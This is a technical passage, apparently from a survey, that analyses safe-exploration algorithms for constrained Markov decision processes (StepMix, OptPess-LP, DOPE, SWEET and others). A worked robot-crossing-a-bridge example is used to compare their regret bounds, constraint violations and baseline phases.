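In conservative exploration, the agent must never earn much less than the baseline, and it has no separate cost to limit. Suppose a company already sends its robot by road, for a reward of 0.4, and requires an expected reward of at least 0.36. The robot earns 1 if it gets across the bridge and 0 if it falls.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) apply the limit to the total reward over all episodes so far, so their agent can use a surplus from earlier episodes to offset a later shortfall. Nine trips by road put the robot $9 \times 0.04 = 0.36$ ahead, which is enough to make up for one crossing that earns nothing. Li and colleagues apply the limit to every episode, so a surplus can't be carried over. The robot has to choose its route at random instead, and if the bridge might always collapse, it can cross with probability $0.04/0.4 = 0.1$.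 Under either limit, the robot crosses once in ten episodes on average.

Li and colleagues' main algorithm, StepMix, increases the probability of exploring as it collects data. Before each episode it computes an optimistic policy, the policy that would be best if every uncertain value turned out well. It then builds $H+1$ candidates, one for each $h$ from 0 to $H$, that follow the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy after that. The candidates range from the optimistic policy itself ($h = 0$) to the baseline ($h = H$).

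For each candidate, StepMix computes a pessimistic estimate of the reward, $\underline V^{h}$, and it looks for the smallest $h$ at which this estimate reaches the required minimum, $V_{\min}$. If that is $h = 0$, the agent runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate qualifies, it runs the baseline to collect more data. In between, it mixes the candidate it has found with the next bolder one, which differs from it only at step $h$, and gives the bolder one the weight

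$$
\rho = \frac{\underline V^{h} - V_{\min}}{\underline V^{h} - \underline V^{h-1}} .
$$

This lowers the pessimistic estimate of the mixture to exactly $V_{\min}$. If the agent knows nothing about the bolder policy, $\underline V^{h-1}$ is 0 and the formula gives the same limit as the coin toss. EpsMix is similar, but it chooses between the full optimistic policy and the baseline at the start of the episode. The robot has only one real choice to make, so the two algorithms are equivalent in its case.

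The robot gains a lot from updating the weight. Suppose it uses the version of Hoeffding's radius that is valid at every count throughout 10,000 episodes, and its results match the true averages. If $q = 0.05$, it needs about 19 crossings, which take about 130 episodes, to show that the bridge earns at least 0.36. If $q = 0.5$, it needs about 330 crossings, which take about 1,200 episodes. After that, the constraint no longer limits the robot, so it can cross every time.

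This is an important difference from a separate cost budget. In conservative exploration, the best policy earns at least as much as the baseline and therefore meets the requirement with room to spare. With a separate cost, the best policy often uses the whole budget, and the agent has to measure its cost ever more precisely. DOPE's regret bound accordingly has the slack as a divisor of the term that grows with $K$, whereas in StepMix's bound it affects only terms that do not grow:

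$$
\sqrt{H^3SAK} \;+\; H^3S^2A \;+\; H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2} + \frac{S}{\kappa}\right) .
$$

Here $\kappa$ is the slack in reward, $\Delta_0$ is the difference in reward between the best policy and the baseline, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is the best possible regret without any constraint.

The fixed terms can still be large. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, $\Delta_0 = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, they add up to 8.4 million. An agent that only ran the baseline would lose 1 per episode, so StepMix's bound is no better than that for more than eight million episodes. StepMix's slack-dependent term contains $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$, whereas the known lower bound, which Yang, Wu and colleagues proved in 2022 for the limit on total reward, contains $\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. Li and colleagues describe the two as matching up to a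 constant, but with these numbers they differ by a factor of 11, and the factor grows as the slack shrinks. It is not known whether this gap is due to the limit applying to every episode or to a weakness in the proof.

StepMix requires only that the baseline's return exceed the minimum; the exact return can be unknown. It can also work from recorded episodes of an unknown safe policy. The agent first learns a baseline from these episodes and reserves half the slack $\kappa$, the margin by which the safe policy's return exceeds the minimum, to cover errors in the learned baseline. The number of recorded episodes required grows as $1/\kappa^2$, so a policy that only just meets the requirement has to be recorded for much longer.

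Li and colleagues tested their algorithms, StepMix and EpsMix, in small random environments with five states, five actions and three steps. Over ten trials per setting, both algorithms followed the baseline at first, then converged to the best policy without violating the constraint. BPI-UCBVI, which has no constraint, also found the best policy but fell below the minimum in early episodes. A stricter minimum delayed both safe algorithms, and a better baseline helped them. Baselines learned from 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes worked almost as well as baselines that were given.

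These tests leave out the hardest part of safe exploration. The baseline gives every action a positive probability, with better actions more likely, and the random transitions can lead from any state to any other, so the agent collects some data on everything by running the baseline alone. Li and colleagues also calculated the baseline's probabilities from the true optimal values, which nobody would have in practice. A baseline like the robot's, which never takes the bridge, would have tested whether the mixing itself makes exploration possible.

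In another test, with four states and two actions, they compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP by treating missing reward as a cost. None of the four algorithms violated the constraint. DOPE, which also starts by running the baseline, was the first to leave it but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so its regret grew at a constant rate throughout the test.

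## Choosing policies that are hopeful about reward and cautious about cost

DOPE and OptPess-LP combine optimism about reward, which leads the planner to try new state-action pairs, with pessimism about cost, which restricts it to policies that are safe in the worst plausible case. Liu and colleagues call this "Optimistic Pessimism in the Face of Uncertainty" and take the idea from bandit problems, in which an episode consists of a single choice. Optimism is the older idea, and an algorithm that uses it alone explores well but unsafely.

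### Optimism about cost as well as reward

OptCMDP, one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, keeps a confidence set of all transition models whose probabilities all lie within their confidence radii of the estimates. Before each episode, the planner chooses a policy and a model from this set together to maximize reward within the budget under that model. It can still use linear programming, with a separate unknown for each combination of state, action and next state, which multiplies the number of unknowns by $S$.

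For the robot, the most favourable model is the one with the smallest plausible $q$. Call it $q_{\text{low}}$, and suppose the robot's results match the true averages, so that $q_{\text{low}} = q - r$, where $r$ is the confidence radius. The planner takes the bridge every time if $q_{\text{low}} \le 0.1$. Otherwise it chooses the probability $p$ for which $p\,q_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, and the true cost then exceeds the budget by

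$$
pq - 0.1 = p(q - q_{\text{low}}) = pr .
$$

The expected overrun per crossing is therefore exactly the confidence radius.

With $q = 0.5$ and a Hoeffding radius valid at every count throughout 10,000 episodes, the robot takes the bridge in each of the first 40 episodes or so and falls about 20 times. After that it crosses less often, and $p$ approaches the safe limit of 0.2 from above but never reaches it, so every episode is over budget. The overruns total about 240 after 10,000 episodes and, with the slightly wider radius needed for a longer run, about 2,700 after a million. The violation grows by a factor of about 11 when the number of episodes grows by a factor of 100, because the radii sum to order $\sqrt K$, as they do in regret. If $q = 0.05$, the robot takes the bridge every time from the start, which is the best policy, and never breaks the constraint.

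The proven bounds on OptCMDP's regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt K$, but later papers state the other factors differently. Liu and colleagues restate the bound as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, and Bura and colleagues as $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Liu and colleagues explain that the original bound contains a count of the possible transitions, which they replaced with $S^2A$.

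### Episodes that cancel one another

The two lighter algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, whose guarantees cover only the signed sum of violations, replace the constraint with a penalty of $\lambda$ times cost. The planner maximises reward minus this penalty, which is an ordinary decision problem that it can solve by working backwards from the last step. After each episode, the agent raises $\lambda$ if the policy was over budget and lowers it if the policy was under.

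This update produces cancellation even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose the robot knows that $q = 0.5$, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the update adds the policy's expected cost minus 0.1 to $\lambda$ after every episode. The bridge is worth $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and the road is worth 0.4, so the robot takes the bridge whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.2. Each bridge episode raises $\lambda$ by 0.4 and each road episode lowers it by 0.1. The robot takes the bridge in the first three episodes and soon settles into a cycle of one bridge episode and four road episodes.

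In this example $\lambda$ equals the signed sum of violations and never rises above 1.5. But the robot runs an over-budget policy in about 2,000 of 10,000 episodes, and the overruns alone add up to about 800. A policy picked at random from the 10,000 would take the bridge with probability 0.2, as the best safe policy does. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues object that regret bounds of this kind guarantee the safety of the final mixture but leave the learning process unsafe. A planner can avoid the problem by adding a further penalty that grows with the size of the violation. This method is known as an augmented Lagrangian, and some algorithms that use it have a $\sqrt K$ bound on the sum of the overruns.

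Even that bound allows some violation in every episode. To rule it out, the agent has to stop being optimistic about cost.

### OptPess-LP, step by step

The OptPess-LP algorithm of Liu and colleagues requires a safe baseline policy and its expected cost $C_b$. The safety proof also works with an upper bound on that cost, so a designer who is unsure can overstate it. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

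1. It updates its visit counts and its estimates of the transitions, rewards and costs. Each pair at each step has a single radius $\beta = \sqrt{Z/\max\{1,N\}}$, which applies to all three kinds of estimate.
2. It adds $(1+SH)\beta$ to the estimated cost of every pair.
3. It adds $\alpha\beta$ to the estimated reward of every pair, where
$$
\alpha = 1 + SH + \frac{4H(1+SH)}{C - C_b} .
$$
4. It computes the baseline's expected cost in the estimated model, using the raised costs. If the result is at least $(C+C_b)/2$, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the budget, it runs the baseline.
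5. Otherwise it solves a linear programme for the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most $C$, and runs that policy.

The policies that qualify in the last step form the pessimistic safe set, and with high probability each of them is truly safe. The $1$ in $(1+SH)\beta$ covers the error in the pair's own cost. The $SH$ covers the error in its transitions, since each of the $S$ next-state probabilities can be wrong by up to $\beta$ and the remaining cost is at most $H$. By the value-difference lemma, with visitation probabilities taken from the estimated model, the raised cost of any policy is then at least its true cost.

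At first, the pessimistic safe set may be empty. Even the safe baseline's raised cost can exceed the budget, because the agent has little data on the pairs that the baseline visits. The agent runs the baseline anyway, relying on the designer's assurance that it is safe. The visit counts rise and the confidence radii shrink until the baseline passes the test. Half the slack is then available, and policies close to the baseline also qualify.

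### Why the reward boost grows as the slack shrinks

In OptPess-LP, the boost has to make up for errors in the estimates and for the possibility that the best safe policy $\pi^*$ is missing from the pessimistic safe set. In ordinary optimistic planning, it has to cover only the errors, because the best policy is always available to the planner.

Suppose the raised cost of $\pi^*$ exceeds its true cost by $D$, so it can be as high as $C + D$. To bring it within budget, one can mix it with the baseline, choosing $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ at the start of the episode. The baseline has passed the test, so its raised cost is at most $(C+C_b)/2$. The mixture qualifies if

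$$
\gamma(C + D) + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{C+C_b}{2} \le C, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma \le \frac{C-C_b}{C-C_b+2D} .
$$

The baseline may earn nothing, so the mixture may earn only a fraction $\gamma$ of the reward of $\pi^*$. For the planner to remain optimistic, the raised reward of $\pi^*$ must therefore be at least $1/\gamma = 1 + 2D/(C-C_b)$ times its true reward. With $D = 0.1$, this factor is 3 when the slack $C-C_b$ is 0.1 and 21 when the slack is 0.01.

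The formula for $\alpha$ follows from this. The true reward is at most $H$, and $D$ is at most $2(1+SH)$ times the expected sum of the radii along the trajectory of $\pi^*$. Multiplying these two bounds together and by $2/(C-C_b)$ gives the last term of $\alpha$. The planner never has to compute the mixture, which appears only in the proof.

The boost is what puts the slack into the main term of the regret bound, since the agent's overestimates of reward, summed over all its visits, are proportional to $\alpha$. With high probability, OptPess-LP violates no constraint and has regret of order

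$$
\frac{H^3}{C-C_b}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(C-C_b)^2,\; C-C_b\}} ,
$$

ignoring logarithms. Part of the second term is the reward lost while the agent is still running the baseline.

### Two million trips by road

Let the robot use OptPess-LP for $K = 10$ million episodes with $\delta = 0.05$. It has three states, two actions, two steps and a slack of 0.1. The logarithm is

$$
Z = \ln\frac{16 \times 3^2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 10^7}{0.05} \approx 25.5 ,
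$$

and the multiplier $1+SH$ is 7. The baseline takes the road and then repeats the same action at step 2, so after $n$ episodes it has visited one pair $n$ times at each step. The estimated cost of both pairs is zero, and all of the raised cost comes from the two penalties. The baseline passes the test when

$$
2 \times 7\sqrt{\frac{25.5}{n}} < 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > 2.0 \text{ million} .
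$$

The robot therefore makes about two million trips by road before it may do anything else. These trips lose 1.2 million units of reward if $q = 0.05$ and 240,000 if $q = 0.5$. They show only that the road is safe, which the designer already knew. The general formula for the length of this phase, $H^4S^3A$ divided by the square of the slack, gives only 86,400 because it omits constants and logarithms.

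Passing the test doesn't help much. The penalty for the untried bridge is $7\sqrt{25.5}$, or about 35, although no crossing can cost more than 1. With a penalty this large, the free half of the slack allows only one crossing in about 700 episodes, whereas a coin toss that used no data would have allowed one in ten from the start.

The reward boost is also very large compared with the differences in reward. For the robot, $\alpha$ is 567, so the untried bridge gets a boost of about 2,860. Even a pair visited in all 10 million episodes has a boost of 0.9, which is more than the true difference in reward between the bridge and the road. If the bridge had earned only 0.3, the robot would have kept preferring it until it had crossed nearly as often as it had taken the road. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about two million, but a robot that never left the road would lose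 only 1.2 million if $q = 0.5$.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how regret grows when $K$ is large enough. It also suggests why the algorithm used the baseline policy so often when Bura and colleagues ran it.

### DOPE: optimism about the model as well

DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) combines OptPess-LP's two adjustments with OptCMDP's freedom to choose a model. The agent adds a penalty to the cost of every state-action pair and a bonus to its reward, where the bonus again has the slack in the denominator. The planner then looks for a policy and a transition model from the confidence set that together maximize the raised reward, while keeping the raised cost *under that model* at most $C$. Bura and colleagues conjectured that the added optimism from choosing the model would keep the pessimistic constraint from limiting exploration too much.

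The policy's safety is less obvious, because the planner can pick a model in which the policy's cost is lower than in the real environment. The penalty therefore has to cover the whole difference between the two. DOPE's penalty for uncertain transitions is $H\bar\beta(s,a)$, where $\bar\beta(s,a)$ is the sum of a pair's radii over all next states. The true model and the chosen one both lie within the radii of the estimate, but they can lie on opposite sides of it, so the L1 distance between them can be as large as $2\bar\beta$. An error of that size in a pair's transitions shifts the expected remaining cost by at most $H$ times half the distance, which equals the penalty. A second, smaller penalty covers the error in the estimated costs. With both penalties added, the policy's cost under the chosen model is at least its true cost, and the planner keeps that penalized cost at or below $C$.

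DOPE begins by running the baseline for a number of episodes $K_o$ fixed in advance, of order

$$
\frac{S^2AH^4}{(C-C_b)^2} ,
$$

again ignoring logarithms. By then the baseline, combined with the true transition model, satisfies the raised constraint with high probability, so the planner's problem has a solution. For a slack below 1, this is shorter by a factor of $S$ than the corresponding phase of OptPess-LP.

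The proof relies on a sufficient condition that one can check for the robot. Twice the baseline's penalty for uncertain costs, plus its penalty for uncertain transitions, must not exceed the slack. The road always leads to the same state, so the variance part of DOPE's radius is zero there. For 10 million episodes and the same overall confidence of 95 per cent, the condition is

$$
\frac{28.3}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1{,}338}{n} \le 0.1 ,
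$$

which holds after about 105,000 trips by road, a nineteenth of what OptPess-LP needs.

DOPE is initially more cautious about the bridge. With 10 million episodes, its total penalty for the untried pair is about 676, compared with 35 for OptPess-LP. Most of DOPE's penalty shrinks as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, so it falls quickly once the crossings begin. It drops below OptPess-LP's after about 1,150 crossings if $q = 0.05$ and about 5,900 if $q = 0.5$. The larger initial penalty has little effect on an agent that starts with some data on every pair, but it matters a great deal for a robot whose baseline never touches the bridge.

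### Tests of DOPE

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and two variants of AlwaysSafe. AlwaysSafe has no regret guarantee and works only in environments where the features relevant to safety can be separated from the rest. It uses this separation to derive a safe baseline, then combines OptCMDP's optimistic choice of model with a constraint that it tightens by a rule of thumb.

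The first task has three states in a ring. At each of six steps, the agent either moves to the next state, at no cost, or stays, which yields the state's number (1, 2 or 3) and has a cost of 1. The budget is 3. The task makes sense if the state's number is a reward, in which case the best safe policy stays in state 3 three times and earns 9. The paper instead describes the number as an objective cost that the agent should minimise, but then an agent that always moved would be optimal and would never need its budget.

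In the second task, a wireless base station sends media packets to a device, which keeps up to 20 of them in a buffer and plays them at random intervals. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The agent tries to keep the buffer from emptying, but it may use the fast service at most five times per episode on average.

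OptPess-LP and DOPE both started from the policy that would be optimal with 20 per cent of the budget. In the ring, this baseline stays in state 3 only 0.6 times per episode on average and earns a reward of 1.8. The results are averages over 20 runs. Violation is measured as the sum of the overruns, and spending under budget does not offset them.

| Algorithm | Violations | Reward in the ring | Reward in media streaming |
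|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Many in both tasks | Low regret | Reaches $\sqrt K$ growth soonest |
| AlwaysSafe | None | Regret has not slowed to $\sqrt K$ growth by the end | Not applicable |
| OptPess-LP | None | Long baseline phase, high regret | Regret still growing at a constant rate |
| DOPE | None | Reaches $\sqrt K$ growth sooner than the other safe algorithms | Constant rate at first, then $\sqrt K$ growth |

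The difference between DOPE and OptPess-LP was clearest in media streaming, as the formulas for their baseline phases would suggest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 550,000 episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP on that task, which has 21 states and a slack of 4. For the ring, they give about 4,000 and 29,000.

DOPE's designers ran this comparison themselves, and according to the paper, nobody had implemented OptCMDP or OptPess-LP before. They kept every algorithm's original radii, which is even-handed, but the constants in those radii were chosen to make the proofs work, and someone using OptPess-LP in practice would probably shrink them first. However, Li and colleagues, who had no stake in either algorithm, later found the same order in their own test.

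The more serious limitation is the choice of baseline. Bura and colleagues obtained it by solving the true problem with a smaller budget, so it already takes the right actions, only less often. In the ring, it goes to state 3 and sometimes stays there, which gives the agent regular data on the pair that matters most. The slack is also large, at 40 per cent of an episode's maximum cost, compared with 5 per cent for the robot, counting a possible cost of 1 at each of its two steps. The experiments show that DOPE can improve on a cautious version of the best policy without breaking the constraint, but they do not test whether it would find a bridge that its baseline never uses. Bura and colleagues also tried less cautious baselines, which lowered regret slightly.

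### Beyond one count per pair

All these planners solve a linear programme whose size grows with the number of states, and they learn about each state-action pair separately. Kitamura and colleagues extend the approach to environments that are too large for either. They assume that the designer can describe every pair by a list of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, and that the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

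$$
P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \mu_h(s')^{\top}\phi(s,a) .
$$

The weights $\mu_h(s')$ are unknown. Data on one pair now carry information about every pair with similar features, so a robot could learn about one bridge by crossing another. Instead of the visit count $N$, the agent keeps a matrix $\Lambda$, the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over all pairs visited at step $h$. It measures its uncertainty about a pair by $\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, which equals $1/\sqrt{1+N}$ if every pair has a feature of its own.

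Kitamura and colleagues also clip their estimates of the remaining cost to the number of steps left, since the true cost can never be higher. For the robot, clipping would reduce the penalty of 35 or 676 on an untried bridge to 1. Once the penalty for the road was small, the robot could take the bridge with a probability of nearly 0.1, as the coin toss permits. OptPess-LP and DOPE do not clip inside their linear programmes, because a clipped cost is no longer a weighted sum of visitation probabilities, which a linear programme requires it to be.

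The replacement is a policy that makes good actions more likely without ruling out the others:

$$
\pi^\lambda(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) + Q_\beta(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_u(s,a)}{\kappa}\right) .
$$

Here $Q_r$ is an optimistic estimate of future reward, $Q_\beta$ is an extra bonus that compensates for the pessimistic constraint, $Q_u$ is a pessimistic estimate of future safety (higher means safer), and $\kappa$ is a small constant. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to safety. Before each episode, the agent first checks whether the policy for a very large $\lambda$ satisfies the pessimistic constraint. If it fails, the agent runs the baseline. If the policy for $\lambda = 0$ passes, the agent runs that one. Otherwise, the agent uses bisection between these two values to find a small $\lambda$ whose policy passes.

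The agent checks every policy against the pessimistic constraint before running it, so with high probability all the policies it runs are safe. With a slack of $\xi$, the number of episodes in which it falls back on the baseline is at most of order $d^3H^4\ln(KH/\delta)/\xi^2$, which grows logarithmically with $K$. The agent's current uncertainty about the baseline triggers these episodes, so they need not all come at the start. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\xi$, and the computing time does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of environment did not keep every episode safe and needed time of order $K^H$, or $10^{40}$ for ten steps and 10,000 episodes.

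In a small environment, the new method has a much weaker guarantee than the older methods. With one feature per state-action pair, $d = SA$, and its bound contains $S^5A^5H^8$, compared with $S^2AH^6$ in DOPE's bound. The new method is useful only where a few features accurately describe the environment, and if the description is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

### Does regret have to grow as the slack shrinks?

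For environments in which the agent keeps separate counts, Kitamura and colleagues list a bound by Yu and colleagues that improves on DOPE's. Apart from a fixed term, it is of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^5K}/\xi$, which is smaller than DOPE's by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The best possible regret without a constraint is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Yu and colleagues' bound is larger than this by a factor of $\sqrt S \times H/\xi$, or about 450 with 20 states, ten steps and a slack of 0.1.

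Every safe algorithm that Kitamura and colleagues compare has a factor of $1/\xi$ in front of $\sqrt K$, and they describe whether this factor can be removed as an open question. The lower bound they quote, which comes from bandit problems, includes the slack $\xi$ only in a term that does not grow with $K$.

A variant of the mountain pass suggests that the factor has to stay, at least when the baseline earns much less than the best policy. The budget is 0.1, the road earns nothing and has a cost of 0.09, and the pass earns 1 and has a cost of either 0.1 or 0.1002. If the pass has a cost of 0.1002, the robot may take it with probability at most $0.01/0.0102$, or about 98 per cent. A million trips over the pass give only about 0.22 units of evidence, too little to distinguish the two costs reliably. A robot with a 95 per cent safety requirement therefore has to keep to this limit in at least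 three quarters of learning runs, even if the true cost is 0.1. In those runs, it loses about 19,600 units of reward over a million episodes. If the road had zero cost, making the slack 0.1, the robot would lose only about 2,000 units under the same uncertainty.

Ten times as much slack reduces the loss to about a tenth, and the loss grows as $\sqrt K$. With four times as many episodes, a difference in cost half as large could cause the same problem, so the robot would lose half as much per episode and twice as much in total. A better planner could not avoid this loss, because it comes from having too little evidence about the pass. The example has only two actions, so it does not explain the extra factors of $\sqrt S$ and $H$.

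### If no safe policy is known

An agent without a safe baseline cannot guarantee safety from the first episode, as the two unmarked bridges showed, but its total violation can still be small. If one bridge always collapses and the other never does, a single crossing reveals which is which. A robot that commits to one of them therefore exceeds its budget in at most one episode, by at most 0.9.

OptPess-PrimalDual is Liu and colleagues' algorithm for an agent that knows only how much slack some policy has. Like the lighter algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, it subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. It lowers its cost estimates by the confidence radii, so untried pairs appear low in cost as well as high in reward. The caution comes from tightening the budget in episode $k$ to $C - \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. Learning errors increase the total violation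 by an amount of order $\sqrt K$, and the sum of the $\epsilon_k$ is of the same order. Liu and colleagues chose the constants so that this sum outweighs the errors, and the remaining violation does not depend on $K$.

The remainder can be enormous. The formula is

$$
\epsilon_k = \frac{5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\,\big(\ln(k/\delta')+1\big)}{\sqrt{k\ln(k/\delta')}}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{16S^2AH} ,
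$$

and the guarantee takes hold once $\epsilon_k$ is at most half the slack. For the robot with $\delta = 0.05$, that happens after about 270 million episodes. The proof allows for a violation of $H - C = 1.9$ in each of them, or about 500 million in total. A robot that took a bridge with $q = 0.5$ in every one of a billion episodes would stay below this figure.

Better constants would not fix a second problem. Liu and colleagues bound the signed sum of the violations, or zero if that sum is negative, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. The planner works backwards and picks the best action in each state, so it produces only deterministic policies. With $q = 0.5$, the robot's deterministic policies are to take the road every time or the bridge every time, while the best safe policy takes the bridge with probability 0.2. To match that policy's average reward, as the regret bound requires,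 the robot has to run the bridge policy in at least about one episode in five, and each of those episodes is 0.4 over budget. The sum of the overruns therefore keeps growing by at least 0.08 per episode, while the signed sum stays bounded.

The bound in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, whose algorithm confines its unsafe policies to an initial estimation phase, holds without any cancellation.

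## Exploring where the model is most uncertain

An agent that runs OptPess-LP or DOPE collects data mainly on state-action pairs that might bring more reward. If the designer later changes the reward or the constraint, the agent may have too little data to plan again. An agent can instead aim to learn the transitions. Among the policies it can show to be safe, it runs the one whose outcome its model predicts least reliably, which leads it to try pairs that lack data, whatever their reward.

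*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) uses this idea in SWEET (Safe reWard-frEe ExploraTion). While exploring, the agent knows the cost function and has a safe baseline, but sees no rewards. Afterwards it receives a reward function, and possibly a new cost function and budget, and has to compute a good policy without collecting more data.

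### One measure of uncertainty for every reward and cost

SWEET scales rewards and costs so that no episode's total can exceed 1. For each policy $\pi$, the planner computes a number $U(\pi)$ that, with high probability, satisfies

$$
\big|V_u^\pi(\hat P) - V_u^\pi(P)\big| \ \le\ U(\pi) \quad \text{for every reward or cost function } u \text{ on this scale.}
$$

The planner uses $U$ in two ways. It adds $U$ to a policy's estimated cost as a pessimistic penalty, and it looks for the policy with the largest $U$ when it decides where to explore. With a budget $C$ and a slack $\kappa$, an agent that keeps separate counts starts with the baseline and repeats four steps:

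1. It runs the current policy for one episode and updates its counts and estimated transitions.
2. It adds $U$ to the baseline's estimated cost. If the result is at least $C - \kappa/2$, it runs the baseline again.
3. Otherwise, it finds all policies whose estimated cost plus $U$ is at most $C$, and picks the one with the largest $U$ for the next episode.
4. If even this largest $U$ is below a threshold $U_{\text{stop}}$, it stops exploring.

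To compute $U$, the planner gives each pair a bonus of $\beta_0 H/N(s,a)$, where $\beta_0$ is a constant. It then approximates the expected total of these bonuses under the estimated model, capped at 1, and sets $U$ to four times the square root of that total. The bonus shrinks as $1/N$, so $U$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, like a confidence radius.

Because of the square root, a policy that rarely visits an untried pair can still have a large $U$. The formula gives such a pair an infinite bonus, so suppose the robot counts zero visits as one, as DOPE does, and $\beta_0 = 10$. After $n$ trips by road, the baseline has $U = 4\sqrt{50/n}$, which falls below 0.05 after 320,000 trips. The untried bridge has a bonus of 20, so a policy that takes it with probability $p$ has a $U$ of at least $4\sqrt{20p}$. To keep this below 0.1, the robot can cross at most once in 32,000 episodes, whereas the coin toss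 allows one crossing in ten.

### A reserve for random actions

Huang and colleagues also have a version for large environments whose transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features. Unlike the agent of Kitamura and colleagues, this one has to learn the features, and it is given a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one. The agent also takes some actions at random, because seeking out uncertainty is not enough in this setting.

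In each round, the algorithm runs $H$ episodes. In episode $h$, it acts at random with probability $\kappa/6$ at each of steps $h-1$ and $h$, and otherwise follows its chosen policy. These random actions can raise the expected cost by at most $2 \times \kappa/6 = \kappa/3$, so the planner lowers the budget by that amount beforehand. The version with separate counts does not lower the budget this way.

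With a slack of 0.1, the robot would act at random at the first step in one episode out of 60 and cross the bridge in half of those, or one episode in 120. These crossings are still rare, but they happen whatever the bridge's $U$ is, because the reserve already covers them.

### Planning for a constraint the agent did not explore under

After exploration, the planner maximises the estimated value of the new reward over all policies whose estimated new cost, plus $U$, is within the new budget. This works only if $U$ is small for every policy the new constraint might allow, including policies that the old constraint ruled out during exploration. But the stopping rule checks $U$ only for policies that were safe under the old constraint.

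The proof bounds $U$ for unsafe policies by mixing them with the baseline. Suppose some unsafe policy still had a large $U$ when the agent stopped. A mixture that runs this policy with a small probability and the baseline otherwise would have been safe. Because $U$ is concave, the mixture would have had at least a proportional share of the unsafe policy's uncertainty. The agent would then have found a safe policy with a $U$ above the threshold and continued exploring. Therefore, if $U$ is capped at 1, no policy can have a $U$ above $4U_{\text{stop}}/\kappa$ when the agent stops.

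For example, suppose $q = 0.5$ and the robot explores under a budget of 0.1. It can never run the policy of always crossing, but its occasional crossings let it predict that policy's cost. If the designer then raises the budget to 0.6, the robot can cross every time without further exploration.

However, concavity makes planning harder. The policies whose cost plus $U$ is within the budget generally no longer form a convex set, so the planner can't search that set with linear programming alone.

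### What "nearly no additional" leaves out

Let $\Delta$ be the Slater constant of the exploration constraint and $\Delta_{\min}$ a lower limit on the Slater constant of any constraint the designer may impose. The number of episodes SWEET needs is at most of order

$$
\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),
$$

ignoring logarithms. Without constraints it is $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the best earlier method. So the title's claim holds for the way the number of episodes grows with the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon and the required accuracy. It treats the slack and the margins as constants, and these can be very small.

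For an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exact stopping threshold $U_{\text{stop}}$ is 0.01 without a constraint and 0.0001 with a constraint whose slack and margins are 0.1. With $\beta_0 = 10$, this lower threshold raises the number of trips needed for the road policy alone from 8 million to 80 billion.

Applying the coin toss to the unconstrained version of the algorithm is a simple alternative to SWEET. The table shows how many times more episodes each method needs than unconstrained exploration, according to the bounds. It assumes $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a baseline with zero cost, and $\kappa = \Delta = \Delta_{\min}$.

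| Slack and margins | SWEET, no constraint on the final policy | Coin toss, no constraint on the final policy | SWEET, new constraint on the final policy | Coin toss, new constraint on the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 10,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 100 | 101 million | 1 million |

Part of the increase under a new constraint is the worst-case factor of $1/\zeta^2$ that Vaswani and colleagues found for a final policy that must strictly meet a constraint. This factor is unrelated to safe exploration. The rest of the increase comes from exploring safely, and in these cases the coin toss has the better bound.

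SWEET's bound is better when the baseline only just meets the budget but much safer policies exist. With a slack of 0.001, a margin of 0.5, a budget of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.001, SWEET takes about eight times as many episodes as unconstrained exploration, and the coin toss takes about 500 times as many. At an accuracy of 0.1, the slack term dominates and the coin toss has the better bound again.

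The scaling also hides part of the difficulty. If each of ten steps can incur a cost of 1, a slack of 0.1 becomes 0.01 after scaling, which is the value in the last row of the table.

Huang and colleagues report that the version that learns its features needs fewer episodes than the best unconstrained methods, with $H^3d^4A^2/\varepsilon^2$ compared with $H^{22}d^7A^9/\varepsilon^{10}$ for an algorithm called FLAMBE. The improvement comes from a better method for the unconstrained problem. The first figure again applies when the slack and the margins are set to 1, and if they are 0.1, the constraint multiplies it by about a million.

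### Several objectives and no preference yet

A designer may know the rewards but not how to weigh them against each other. For example, a delivery company might care about both speed and energy use and want to compare several compromises. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes an algorithm for this case, PF-CSTRL. The agent records all the rewards and costs while it explores, and the designer supplies the weights afterwards.

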